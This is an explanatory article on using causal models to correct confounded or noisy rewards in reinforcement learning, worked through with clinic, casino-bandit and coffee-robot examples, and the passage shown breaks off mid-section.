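# Using causal models to correct reward signals in reinforcement learning

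## How an agent learns from reward, and what it means for an action to cause one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. Causal inference is the study of what an action causes, as opposed to what merely accompanies it. Both fields deal with what would happen if someone acted differently, but they developed with almost no contact, as Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) observe in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

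An agent treats the reward recorded after an action as evidence of what the action is worth. But that reward sometimes depends less on the action than on chance or a hidden factor that also prompted the action. Correcting the reward with a causal model means estimating what the action itself would have produced, then training the agent on that estimate, either alone or mixed with the recorded reward.

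### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s'. "Markov" means that the chances of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

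G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

One family of algorithms learns a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, the return to expect from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known member, moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards a learning target after every step:

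target = r + γ max Q(s', a')

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [target − Q(s, a)]

The target combines one observed reward with the agent's current guess at the best it can do from the next state. If the old estimate is 4, the target is 6 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.2.

Because the target includes an estimate of the next state's value, a reward gradually raises the values of the steps that lead to it. In Murphy's example, a corridor of three cells has a reward of 1 beyond the last cell, and γ is 0.9. In the first episode (one run from start to finish), the value of stepping forward from the last cell rises to 1. The middle cell's value reaches 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell's value reaches 0.81 in the third. Errors in the reward spread in the same way. If the true reward for the last step were 0.5 but the log recorded it as 1, all three values would be double what they should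 be.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. After an episode they make each action the agent took more likely or less likely, according to the return that followed. Leaving out a discounting term, the update is:

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more probable, and G − b scales the step. Without the baseline b, an agent whose returns are all positive would reinforce every action it tried, good or bad, and would have to learn from differences in how strongly it reinforced them. A common choice for b is V(s), the policy's average return from that state. Then G − V(s) is a one-sample estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. Here Q now stands for the return under the current policy.

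Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so a push of equal weight on every action cancels out. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the baseline as a reference point and notes that the gradient estimates vary less, even though the rewards vary as much as before.

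An online agent acts in its environment and learns from what follows. An offline agent learns from a fixed data set produced by somebody else's choices, and the rule behind those choices is called the behaviour policy. Q-learning works with either kind of data because its update uses only s, a, r and s'. It provably converges to the correct values if it stores them in a table, its step sizes shrink suitably, and the data cover every state-action pair infinitely often. The proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that the rewards in the data are the ones the agent would receive if it took the same action in the same state.

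### Seeing, doing and imagining

That assumption can fail in ordinary circumstances. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses an example from Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most of the causal methods in this field. People who visit the doctor are more often ill, but staying away from the doctor makes nobody healthier.

Some invented numbers make the case exact. In a given week one person in five is ill. Of the ill, 80% visit a doctor. Of the well, 5% do, perhaps for a check-up. At the end of the week everyone reports a health score Y, which plays the part of the reward:

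Y = 10 − 6·I + 2·I·A + N

Here I is 1 if a person is ill and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the person visited. Illness subtracts six points. A visit gives two of them back to an ill person and does nothing for a well one. N is chance, such as a bad night or good news, and is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1.

Adding an equation for how A depends on I gives a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that define each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The equations can be drawn as a causal graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in this case I → A, I → Y and A → Y. Illness is a confounder because it affects both the action and the reward.

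The graph contains much less information than the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which the sign of one coefficient determines which of two treatments is better. Flipping the sign reverses the ranking but leaves the graph unchanged, so ranking treatments requires data as well as a graph.

Three different questions now have three different answers.

The average observed reward, E[Y | a], is how people who took action a feel on average. Four in five of those who visited the doctor are ill, so their average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. Only one in twenty of those who stayed at home is ill, and their average is 9.7. Going by the records, a visit lowers the reward by 2.9 points.

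The interventional reward, E[Y | do(a)], is how people would feel on average if someone sent them all to the doctor. To compute it, we replace the equation for A with a constant and leave every other equation unchanged. Illness then no longer affects who goes, so one visitor in five is ill, as in the population, and the average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2. Keeping everyone at home gives 8.8, so a visit raises the average by 0.4 points.

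da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two formulas side by side. Without the state, and with u for the confounder, they read:

E[Y | a] = Σ E[Y | a, u] P(u | a)

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, u] P(u)

Both sums run over the values of u and differ only in their weights. Anyone whose records include u can calculate the interventional reward from them. Identification is the problem of showing that the available data suffice for such a calculation under stated assumptions. It becomes hard when u is missing, as in a clinic whose files omit how ill the patients were.

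The third question concerns a single person. Anna stayed at home and scored 3. What would she have scored if she had gone? Neither 9.2 nor 6.8 will do, because her score carries information about her week. Finding her counterfactual reward takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. A well person who stays at home scores at least 9, so Anna was ill. Then 10 − 6 + N = 3, and N must have been −1.
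2. Change the action. Set A to 1, whatever Anna's reasons were for staying in.
3. Recompute the outcome. With the same illness and the same bad luck, Y = 10 − 6 + 2 − 1 = 5.

Usually the evidence is consistent with a range of noise values, so the first step assigns probabilities to them and the answer is an average weighted by those probabilities.

The Pearl Causal Hierarchy, as Bareinboim and colleagues call it, has three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Each level demands more knowledge than the one before. For example, suppose that visitors' scores contained −N where the equation has +N. Because the distribution of N is symmetric about zero, every record and every experiment would look the same, but Anna's counterfactual score would be 7.

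### Who needs a causal model

Schulte and Poupart use a sports example to show when seeing an action and making it happen lead to different predictions. A player shoots only when fit and close to the goal. A shot from there scores only if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not, and each is fit half the time. A coach who learns from match records that leave out fitness will find that close-range shots score half the time. If the coach then orders the player to shoot whenever they are close to the goal, the rate falls to a quarter. The player knows their own fitness, so their predictions are the same in both cases. When they are fit, a close-range shot scores half the time, whether they chose it or the coach ordered it.

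Schulte and Poupart's general result is that the two averages coincide for any learner who observes all the causes of the recorded actions. An online agent meets this condition because its policy depends only on its own observations and perhaps a random number generator. People can fail to meet it. They give the example of a gambler who may not realise that drinking affects their bets. The problem hardly arises for a program, because its inputs are explicit. It also does not arise in offline learning when nothing is hidden, as with records of Go games, where the whole position is on the board.

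When an agent learns from its own actions, its statistical estimates of rewards and transitions are already causal. They may not be when it learns offline from the actions of someone who saw more than it does. The claim by da Costa Cunha and colleagues that standard reinforcement learning estimates rewards and transitions statistically, not causally, is therefore too broad.

Counterfactuals complicate this a little. The coach may ask whether a player who was close to the goal and held back would have scored with a shot. Holding back shows that the player was unfit, so the chance is zero, not a quarter. Schulte and Poupart call this a what-if question, which takes account of the action but not the outcome. A hindsight question also uses the outcome. If a fit player passes up a shot and the team scores a moment later, the goalkeeper must have been unfit, so the shot would certainly have gone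 in. Before the outcome was known, the chance was one half. Online experience is enough to answer what-if questions, but hindsight questions require a structural causal model even online.

### Three ways for a reward to mislead

A reward can have three easily confused faults that need different remedies: it may be confounded, reflect luck, or measure the wrong thing. Two checks tell them apart. Collecting many more records of the same kind reduces the effect of luck but not the other two faults. Choosing actions at random removes confounding, because no hidden factor then influences the choice. Neither check corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing.

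Confounding biases the estimates, and more data does not remove the bias. With a million more records, the estimates for visiting the doctor and staying at home would still settle on 6.8 and 9.7. The error can be extreme, as in the two-treatment example from Bareinboim and colleagues. One treatment would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, but no patient in the records recovered under it, because physicians give it only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom can recover. A causal model can correct this bias if its assumptions hold and the data identify the interventional reward.

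Luck consists of chance events that affect the reward and are independent of the action. In the sporting example, the goalkeeper's fitness is luck. Whether a factor is a confounder depends on who is learning, since the player's fitness is a confounder for the coach but part of the state for the player. Luck makes single rewards noisy but leaves them right on average, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Averaging can still be slow. Murphy notes that returns sampled over whole episodes are unbiased but have high variance, because they add up many random rewards. Noise can also be harmful in Q-learning, because taking the maximum over several uncertain estimates tends to favour whichever action has been lucky so far.

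Baselines are the standard way to reduce this noise and need no causal model, but they don't correct confounding. A baseline subtracts the same number from the return of every action in a state, so the spurious gap of 2.9 points between visiting and staying at home would remain. A causal model can reduce noise differently, by comparing two actions under the same chance events. Anna's two scores, 3 and 5, share one value of N, so their difference gives the effect of the visit on her without noise, from a single episode. Counterfactual world models, learned simulators that rerun an episode with its chance events held fixed, build on this idea. The drawback is that the result depends on the equations, as the rival answer of 7 shows.

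Correcting for confounding and luck does not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that Y recorded how pleased patients were when they left the surgery, and that needless antibiotics pleased them. An agent trained on plentiful, accurate and unconfounded records would still learn to hand out antibiotics. Bareinboim and colleagues define the reward function as a measure of performance from the system designer's perspective. It enters the causal model from outside, and calculating E[Y | do(a)] cannot test whether Y was the right goal. A causal model can help here only if it also contains the quantity the designer cares about, such as health a month later, along with some data on it. Otherwise, better correction for confounding and luck will make the agent pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

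## How confounding distorts the learning signal

### A clinic whose records leave out severity

Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of severe and mild cases of a disease. The doctors can tell them apart, and they treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.4 in severe cases and from 0.7 to 0.9 in mild ones. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The clinic's records list who received treatment and who recovered, but not how ill anyone was.

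For 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| All | 500 | 250 | 500 | 300 |

An agent that learns from the records has only the bottom row. In that row, the average observed reward is 250/500 = 0.50 for treating and 300/500 = 0.60 for not treating. The interventional rewards weight severe and mild cases equally, as in the population, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 for treating and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 for not treating. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, but the agent learns that treatment lowers it by 10.

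The probability of recovery is 0.5 lower for severe cases than for mild ones, whether or not the doctor treats them. Severe patients make up 80% of the treated group but only 50% of the clinic, so the observed reward for treating is too low by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. They make up 20% of the untreated group, so the observed reward for not treating is too high by the same amount. Together, these errors lower the estimated effect of treatment by 0.30, from its true value of 0.20 to −0.10.

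To the agent, severity is reward noise that doesn't average out because it is correlated with the action. The size of the bias depends on how closely the doctors' choices follow severity. If they treat a share p of severe patients and 1 − p of mild ones, the effect estimated from the records is 0.20 − 0.5 × (2p − 1). At p = 0.5, severity doesn't affect the doctors' choices and the estimate is correct. At p = 0.7, the two actions look equally good, and above that their ranking is reversed.

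An agent that learns from these records without correcting for confounding will treat nobody. It will predict that 60% of its patients will recover, but only 45% will, compared with 55% under the doctors it learned from.

Importance sampling, a standard tool for offline data, does not solve the problem. It weights each recorded reward by the probability of the action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the result is still biased under confounding, because the true probabilities depend on the hidden factor. In the clinic's records, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, the agent therefore counts each treated recovery twice, which gives 500 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 0.50 again. The correct calculation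 needs the severity column, which is missing from the records. It would weight the 160 recoveries among severe patients by 1/0.8 and the 90 among mild patients by 1/0.2, giving 200 + 450 = 650 recoveries per 1,000 patients.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong value

In a problem with many steps, each update builds on earlier estimates and passes their errors on. The usual model is the confounded Markov decision process, which adds a hidden factor U to every step. In Rawat's version, slightly simplified, a step runs as follows:

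U ~ P(U | s)

a ~ μ(a | s, U)

r = f(s, a, U) + noise

s' ~ P(s' | s, a, U)

Here μ is the behaviour policy, and "~" means "is a random draw from". The learner sees s, a, r and s' but not U, and its own policy can depend only on s.

To turn the clinic into such a process, suppose that the disease is chronic and patients return every month. Each month a patient's case is severe or mild with equal probability, whatever happened before, and a good month earns a reward of 1. If every reward is too high by b, then the error e in a policy's value satisfies

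e = b + γe, so e = b / (1 − γ)

With b = 0.15 and γ = 0.9, the error approaches 1.5 over repeated updates. If the agent starts from the correct value, the error is 0.15 after the first full round of updates, 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.285 after the second, and about 0.41 after the third. The agent eventually values never treating at 6.0 instead of the true 4.5, and always treating at 5.0 instead of the true 6.5.

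A large error in the values doesn't always lead to bad decisions. If the bias b were the same for every state and action, and the process never ended, all values would shift by b/(1 − γ) and the best action would not change. When episodes can end, even a constant bias matters, because a positive one makes longer episodes look better. The clinic's bias does harm because it has opposite signs for the two actions.

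A hidden factor can also distort what the agent learns about the next state. Rawat gives the example of an engine with low or high mileage, which its operator can keep or replace. Each period the engine has a hidden grade, good or bad with equal probability. A low-mileage engine moves to high mileage with probability 0.3 if its grade is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The operator keeps a good low-mileage engine with probability 0.25 and a bad one with probability 0.75. Keeping every low-mileage engine would therefore lead to high mileage half the time, but among the engines the operator actually kept, the proportion is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A sensible policy is to keep low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones. The difference of 0.1 lowers the estimated value of this policy from 5.34 to 4.74, even though the grade doesn't directly affect any reward. Rawat's simulations reproduce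 this gap of 0.60. When the log includes the grade and the estimate adjusts for it, the remaining error is about 0.01.

In both examples the hidden factor is new at every step. Schulte and Poupart contrast such "memoryless" confounders with "global" ones, which stay fixed for a whole episode, such as the player's fitness in their match records. They calculate the value of being close to the goal for a policy that shoots half the time and otherwise passes. A pass keeps possession half the time, which gives another chance to shoot. With the scoring rate of 1/2 from the records, the value satisfies V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × V, so V = 1/3. With the true rate of 1/4 for a shot on the coach's orders, V = 1/6. Using the records' rate therefore doubles the estimated value of the position as well as that of the shot.

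### Why an agent's own experience is usually safe

A hidden factor causes confounding only if it influenced the recorded actions. If the clinic's doctors had chosen treatments by coin toss, severity would still be missing from the records, but the averages would be the correct 0.65 and 0.45. Rawat makes a similar distinction: the agent in a partially observable process accounts for missing information when it plans, whereas standard estimators in a confounded process produce biased estimates with no sign of the bias.

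This is why, as Schulte and Poupart argue, an agent exploring on its own is safe from confounding. Rewards come after actions and so cannot cause them. Any association between action and reward that is not the action's own effect must then come from a common cause. Such a cause can reach the action only through the agent's observations, which the agent can hold fixed when it compares rewards. If O contains all the direct causes of the action, apart from pure chance, then

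E[Y | O, a] = E[Y | O, do(a)]

Once O is fixed, the remaining variation in the action is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward or the next state. It is therefore also unrelated to anything else that affects the values an agent computes from them.

Schulte and Poupart call their condition observation-equivalence. It requires the behaviour policy and the policy being learned to rely on the same observations, though the policies themselves may differ. An agent that takes a random action one time in ten to explore meets the condition. So does one that learns from a stored buffer of its own past experience, since its earlier policies used the same sensors. Data from another person can also meet it, if that person saw no more than the learner does.

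Their driving example, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, does not meet the condition. A human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car ahead, while a drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not their lights. The tail light is a confounder for a program that learns from the drone's data. If the program drives the car itself and sees the lights, the confounding disappears. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the journal version of their paper, Schulte and Poupart (2025) propose a practical test of whether the learner could have executed the behaviour policy. If it could not, confounding may arise. The clinic's agent fails this test because it could not treat 80% of severe cases without knowing which cases are severe.

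Suppose the agent now runs the clinic. It still cannot see severity, but its choices no longer depend on severity either, so half of its patients are severe whichever action it takes. Even if it starts with estimates from the misleading records, it soon corrects them. It treats nobody at first, and its estimate of the recovery rate without treatment falls from 0.60 towards 0.45. Once that estimate drops below 0.50, treating looks better, so the agent tries it and finds that 65% of treated patients recover.

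Data from an agent's own actions can still be confounded if the learner cannot observe everything that influenced those actions. Suppose an agent acts on a camera image but stores only a short text description of each scene. If its successor learns from these descriptions, anything visible in the image but missing from the text can be a confounder.

Hindsight questions remain an exception, because the agent can hold fixed the causes of an action but not its effects, and the reward is an effect. Suppose the agent has run the clinic for years and can now see severity. A mild patient goes untreated and does not recover, and we want to know whether treatment would have worked. Of every 100 mild patients, 90 recover with treatment and 70 without. If treatment never harms anyone, it would save 20 of the 30 who fail to recover without it, so it would have worked for this patient with probability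 2/3. But treatment could instead save all 30 and harm 10 of the other 70, in which case it would certainly have worked. Every possible trial would give the same results in both cases, so only further assumptions about how treatment works can decide between them.

### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an agent that chooses its own actions and estimates every interventional reward correctly, yet still performs poorly. The setting is a bandit problem, a repeated one-step decision in which the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward.

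A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its research shows that two things together determine which machine a gambler prefers: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers themselves are unaware of this. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The machines can sense both, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. Asterisks mark the machine that gamblers naturally choose:

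| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of 0.10 and 0.20. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors pay random gamblers to play random machines. They find that both machines pay exactly 30%, the average of each row, so the casino passes the inspection.

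Standard bandit algorithms do no better than the inspectors. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested four of them, and all chose the better machine about as often as random choice would. The algorithms' payout estimates were correct, since each machine does pay 0.30 when the choice ignores the gambler's inclination.

But 0.30 is an average over two groups. People inclined towards M1 are either sober with no blinking or drunk with blinking. Their probability of winning is 0.15 on M1 and 0.45 on M2 (the average of 0.50 when sober and 0.40 when drunk). For people inclined towards M2, the two probabilities are reversed. Players who always choose the machine they are not inclined towards therefore win three times as often as players who follow their inclination.

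Gamblers cannot observe the hidden factors, and their only evidence of these factors is their own inclination. An experiment that randomises their choices without recording what they were inclined to choose removes the bias but also loses this information.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose a different rule for choosing. The usual rule is to take the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. Their regret decision criterion is to take the one with the highest

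E[Y_a | X = x]

where X is the machine the agent is about to play and Y_a is the reward that machine a would bring. When a differs from x, this is a counterfactual quantity, since it concerns people who were about to do something else. With two machines, the agent can calculate it from the patrons' results and the inspectors' results together. Half of the inspectors' players on M2 would have chosen M2 anyway, and those players win 15% of the time. If q is the rate for the other half, then

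0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45

With three or more machines, this calculation has too many unknowns, so the agent must experiment by stopping just before it acts, noting which machine it was inclined to choose, and then choosing one at random. This is possible only if someone can read the inclination before it becomes an action and then override it. Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that a counterfactual can be well defined mathematically even when no experiment can measure it.

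In the clinic, the criterion and the interventional rewards lead to the same choice, which is to treat. Patients whom the doctors chose to treat recover at a rate of 0.50, and would have recovered at a rate of 0.30 without treatment. Patients whom the doctors left untreated recover at a rate of 0.60, and would have recovered at a rate of 0.80 with treatment. The doctors' inclination helps predict a patient's recovery, but treatment is better by 0.2 in both groups. Knowing an inclination improves the choice only if the best action depends on it.

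In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion and extend it to problems with many steps, where the policy depends on both the state and the intended action. For bandits, they prove that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, and that the two perform equally well when there is no confounding. They can also perform equally well when there is confounding, as in the clinic example.

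### Causal Thompson sampling

To test the criterion, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built it into Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, based on the wins and losses so far. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. A machine with few plays has a wide distribution that sometimes produces a high draw, so the algorithm keeps exploring until the distributions barely overlap.

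Causal Thompson sampling makes three changes:

1. It keeps a separate distribution for each combination of inclination and machine, and looks at its inclination before every draw.
2. It fills in the payouts for following an inclination from records of other gamblers, so that only the payouts for going against it remain to be learned.
3. It favours the machine that currently looks better by shrinking the other machine's draw. The shrinking factor is 1 minus the difference between the two estimates. With estimates of 0.45 and 0.15, the factor is 0.7.

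Besides the casino, the simulations included a "paradoxical switching" game. M1 wins more often in gamblers' own results (40% against 15%), but M2 wins slightly more often in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). The best strategy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 60% of the time for people inclined towards M1 and 30% for people inclined towards M2.

Each run lasted 1,000 plays, and the figures below are averages over 1,000 runs. They show regret, the total reward lost compared with a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine:

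| Algorithm | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, ignoring inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling, with inclination as an extra input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The casino figure of 150 is as expected, since a player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% loses an average of 0.15 per play. Most of the improvement comes from giving an ordinary algorithm the player's inclination as an input (middle row), which removes 93% of the excess regret in the casino and 89% in the other game. The records of other gamblers and the shrinking factor account for the rest of the improvement.

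In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer objected that if the agent can measure its intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the agent receives some information before each choice. The reviewer also asked why the algorithm in the middle row had no access to the records of other gamblers, since it should do at least as well with them. The authors agreed that contextual methods can solve the problem by treating intent as context, and described this as the essence of their proposal. They said their new contributions were the distinction between intended and executed actions in bandit problems, and the use of observational records to give the algorithm a head start.

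The same reviewer noticed that this head start depends on other gamblers' inclinations arising in the same way as the agent's own. A sober agent who learned from drunk gamblers would start with the wrong estimates.

### How far the two positions conflict

The two positions are mathematically compatible. The standard algorithms in the casino estimate a payout of 0.30 for each machine. This is the correct interventional reward, as Schulte and Poupart's argument implies for an agent that learns from its own actions. The algorithms lose money because they ignore the inclination, which is useful information. Once the inclination is treated as an observation, the average reward for each combination of inclination and machine is also a causal quantity, and ordinary online learning learns it.

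Researchers still disagree about whether artificial agents have inclinations whose causes they cannot observe. Bareinboim and colleagues defend the casino as realistic by citing cognitive science research suggesting that people are often unaware of why they act as they do. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's inputs are explicit, which seems right for a program that acts alone. If such a program computes an inclination from its own observations, the inclination adds no information about the payouts beyond what the observations already contain. For example, a program with no information about the blinking lights would have no preferences that depended on them.

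The casino is a better model of a program that works with a person. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance. A system that discards human input can do worse than one that uses it, and they give a planning method for cases where the system can request that input only a limited number of times. Suppose we change one number in the clinic example, so that treatment lowers the recovery rate of mild patients from 0.7 to 0.5 but still helps severe ones. A randomised trial would then find a recovery rate of 0.45 for both actions, and a program without data on severity would have no basis for choosing between them. If the program did what the doctor was inclined to do, the recovery rate would be 0.51.

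## Learning a causal model and reading an action's reward from it

An agent that runs the clinic itself soon finds out that treatment works, but an agent that has only the clinic's records must calculate the interventional reward. The designer starts from a causal graph, fits an equation to each variable in it, checks whether the data identify E[Y | do(a)], computes that quantity and uses it in the learning target.

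### Getting the graph

People who know the domain often draw the causal graph. For the clinic, a doctor would draw arrows from severity to both treatment and recovery, and from treatment to recovery. The main advantage of asking an expert is that the graph can include severity, which the records omit. An algorithm that searches the two recorded columns can find that treatment and recovery are associated, but several graphs explain that association equally well, including one in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor influences both.

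Experts often know only part of the causal graph. Méndez-Molina, Morales and Sucar, in *Causal Discovery and Reinforcement Learning*, note that a completely defined causal model is hard to obtain in the real world. Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid graphs because the channels from cause to effect in economics are often too complex to draw.

An agent can learn part of the causal graph by acting. If it picks an action at random and the distribution of some later variable changes, the action caused the change. Méndez-Molina and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called Causal-Q-Learning and test it on the "coffee task". An office robot must go to a shop, buy coffee and deliver it to a user, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Six yes-or-no variables describe the state, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has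 the coffee. The robot can change location, buy coffee, get the umbrella or deliver the coffee. It receives a reward of 0.9 when the user has coffee, 0.1 for being dry and 0.05 for each sub-goal, such as reaching the shop. It receives a penalty of 1 for going without the umbrella when it rains, and 0.1 in all other cases.

For 30 episodes, the robot runs ordinary Q-learning and stores the state before and after each action, along with whether the reward was positive. A search algorithm then builds a separate graph for each action, changing arrows until the graph's score stops improving. The researchers forbid arrows that run backwards in time or connect variables at the same moment. For the next 30 episodes, the robot uses the graphs to estimate each action's chance of an immediate positive reward. If the highest chance exceeds 0.7, the robot takes the corresponding action regardless of its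 exploration rule. The two phases then alternate.

The results, averaged over 10 trials of 600 episodes, depended on how much the robot explored. When it acted at random 90% of the time, all four graphs were correct by episode 200 and its reward rose whenever it used them, but it acted too randomly to settle on a good policy. When it acted at random only 10% of the time, the graphs were wrong and it lost reward each time it relied on them. It did best when exploration started at 90% and then decayed. With fast and medium decay, it recovered all four graphs and found the best policy in fewer episodes than ordinary Q-learning. With the slowest decay, its rewards had not converged by episode 600, when about half its actions were still random.

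This experiment tests whether a graph speeds up learning, but it provides little evidence about correcting rewards. The robot observes the whole state, so nothing is confounded, and the recorded reward enters the Q-learning target unchanged. The graphs also cover only one step ahead, which is enough here because the small bonuses mark the route. Méndez-Molina and colleagues have not yet tested the method with sparse rewards or larger sets of states and actions. *Learning by Doing* (Cai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem of confounding. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Vo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an online framework that learns the graph and the policy together to correct for confounders.

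An agent that can choose its actions at random has little confounding left to correct, so graphs learned by intervening are most reliable where rewards need the least correction. These graphs can still reduce the amount of data the agent needs and reveal faults in old records. If 65% of the patients an agent treats recover, but the records show 50%, the agent has good evidence that the records omit a confounder. Even an agent that intervenes must make assumptions about the variables it cannot set. The coffee robot controls its own actions but not the weather, so drawing an arrow from rain to any later variable requires assuming that no hidden factor affects both.

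### Fitting the mechanisms

The graph determines which inputs each equation needs. In the coffee task, whether the robot is wet after a trip depends on whether it was raining, whether it had the umbrella and whether it was already wet. The robot therefore has to learn 8 probabilities instead of the 64 it would need if every state variable mattered. In larger problems, designers use neural networks for the equations, but the graph still determines their inputs.

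An equation can fit the data well without being causal. A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone will give 50% for treated patients and 60% for untreated ones. New patients of the same doctors will recover at those rates too, so the model's predictions will hold on held-out records. The error appears only when someone changes how the clinic assigns treatment. Identification therefore has to be a separate step, which relies on assumptions about the graph as well as on the fit.

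### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Suppose the clinic starts to record severity. The usual route is then back-door adjustment. Let C be a set of recorded variables. If the action affects none of them, and together they block every path between action and reward that begins with an arrow into the action, then

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, c] P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of C. The clinic has one such path, treatment ← severity → recovery, and severity blocks it. Adjusting for severity is the calculation that gave the correct rewards earlier, 0.65 for treating and 0.45 for not treating, and the clinic could now do it from its own records. It needs treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, nobody could say how often untreated severe patients recover, and the formula would have no answer. That gap would at least be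 visible in the records.

If the doctors had also considered whether patients lived alone, and this affected recovery, the adjusted figures would be wrong, but the missing confounder would not be visible in them. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption of no unmeasured confounders restrictive and untestable from the data. When there are many steps, the assumption must hold at each one, given the history recorded so far. Rawat calls this sequential exchangeability and pairs it with consistency, the assumption that the observed outcome is the one that the actions taken would produce.

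Adjusting for an inaccurate record of the confounder removes only part of the bias. Suppose a nurse's note records severity correctly for 90% of patients, with errors unrelated to anything else. Adjusting for the note gives estimates of 0.58 for treating and 0.52 for not treating. The ranking is now right, but the estimated effect is 0.06 when the true effect is 0.20.

### Using an instrument

If the clinic has no record of severity, it can look for an instrument, which is a variable that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the reward only through the action. Suppose the drug is plentiful on half the days and scarce on the rest, for reasons unrelated to the patients. On plentiful days the doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, or 60% overall. On scarce days they treat 70% and 10%, or 40% overall. Across all days, they still treat 80% of severe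 cases and 20% of mild ones.

The recovery rate is 0.57 on plentiful days and 0.53 on scarce ones. Since only treatment differs between them,

effect of treatment = (0.57 − 0.53) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20

Subtracting treatment's contribution on plentiful days gives 0.57 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.45 for treating nobody, and adding 0.20 gives 0.65 for treating everybody. The clinic recovers both interventional rewards without knowing how ill anyone was. The example is easy because treatment helps severe and mild patients equally. Otherwise, the ratio would give more weight to patients whose treatment depended more on the supply.

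We can check from the records whether the supply changes treatment, but not whether it affects recovery in some other way. Suppose scarce days are also busy days, and hurried nursing lowers the recovery rate on those days by 0.02. The ratio becomes 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. An error of two percentage points in recovery becomes an error of ten points in the estimated effect, because the supply changes the treatment of only one patient in five. A weaker instrument would magnify the error more.

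### A bias that grows as the agent learns

Li and colleagues apply instruments to an agent that generates its own data. They write the observed reward as the true reward plus noise,

R = r(S, A) + ε

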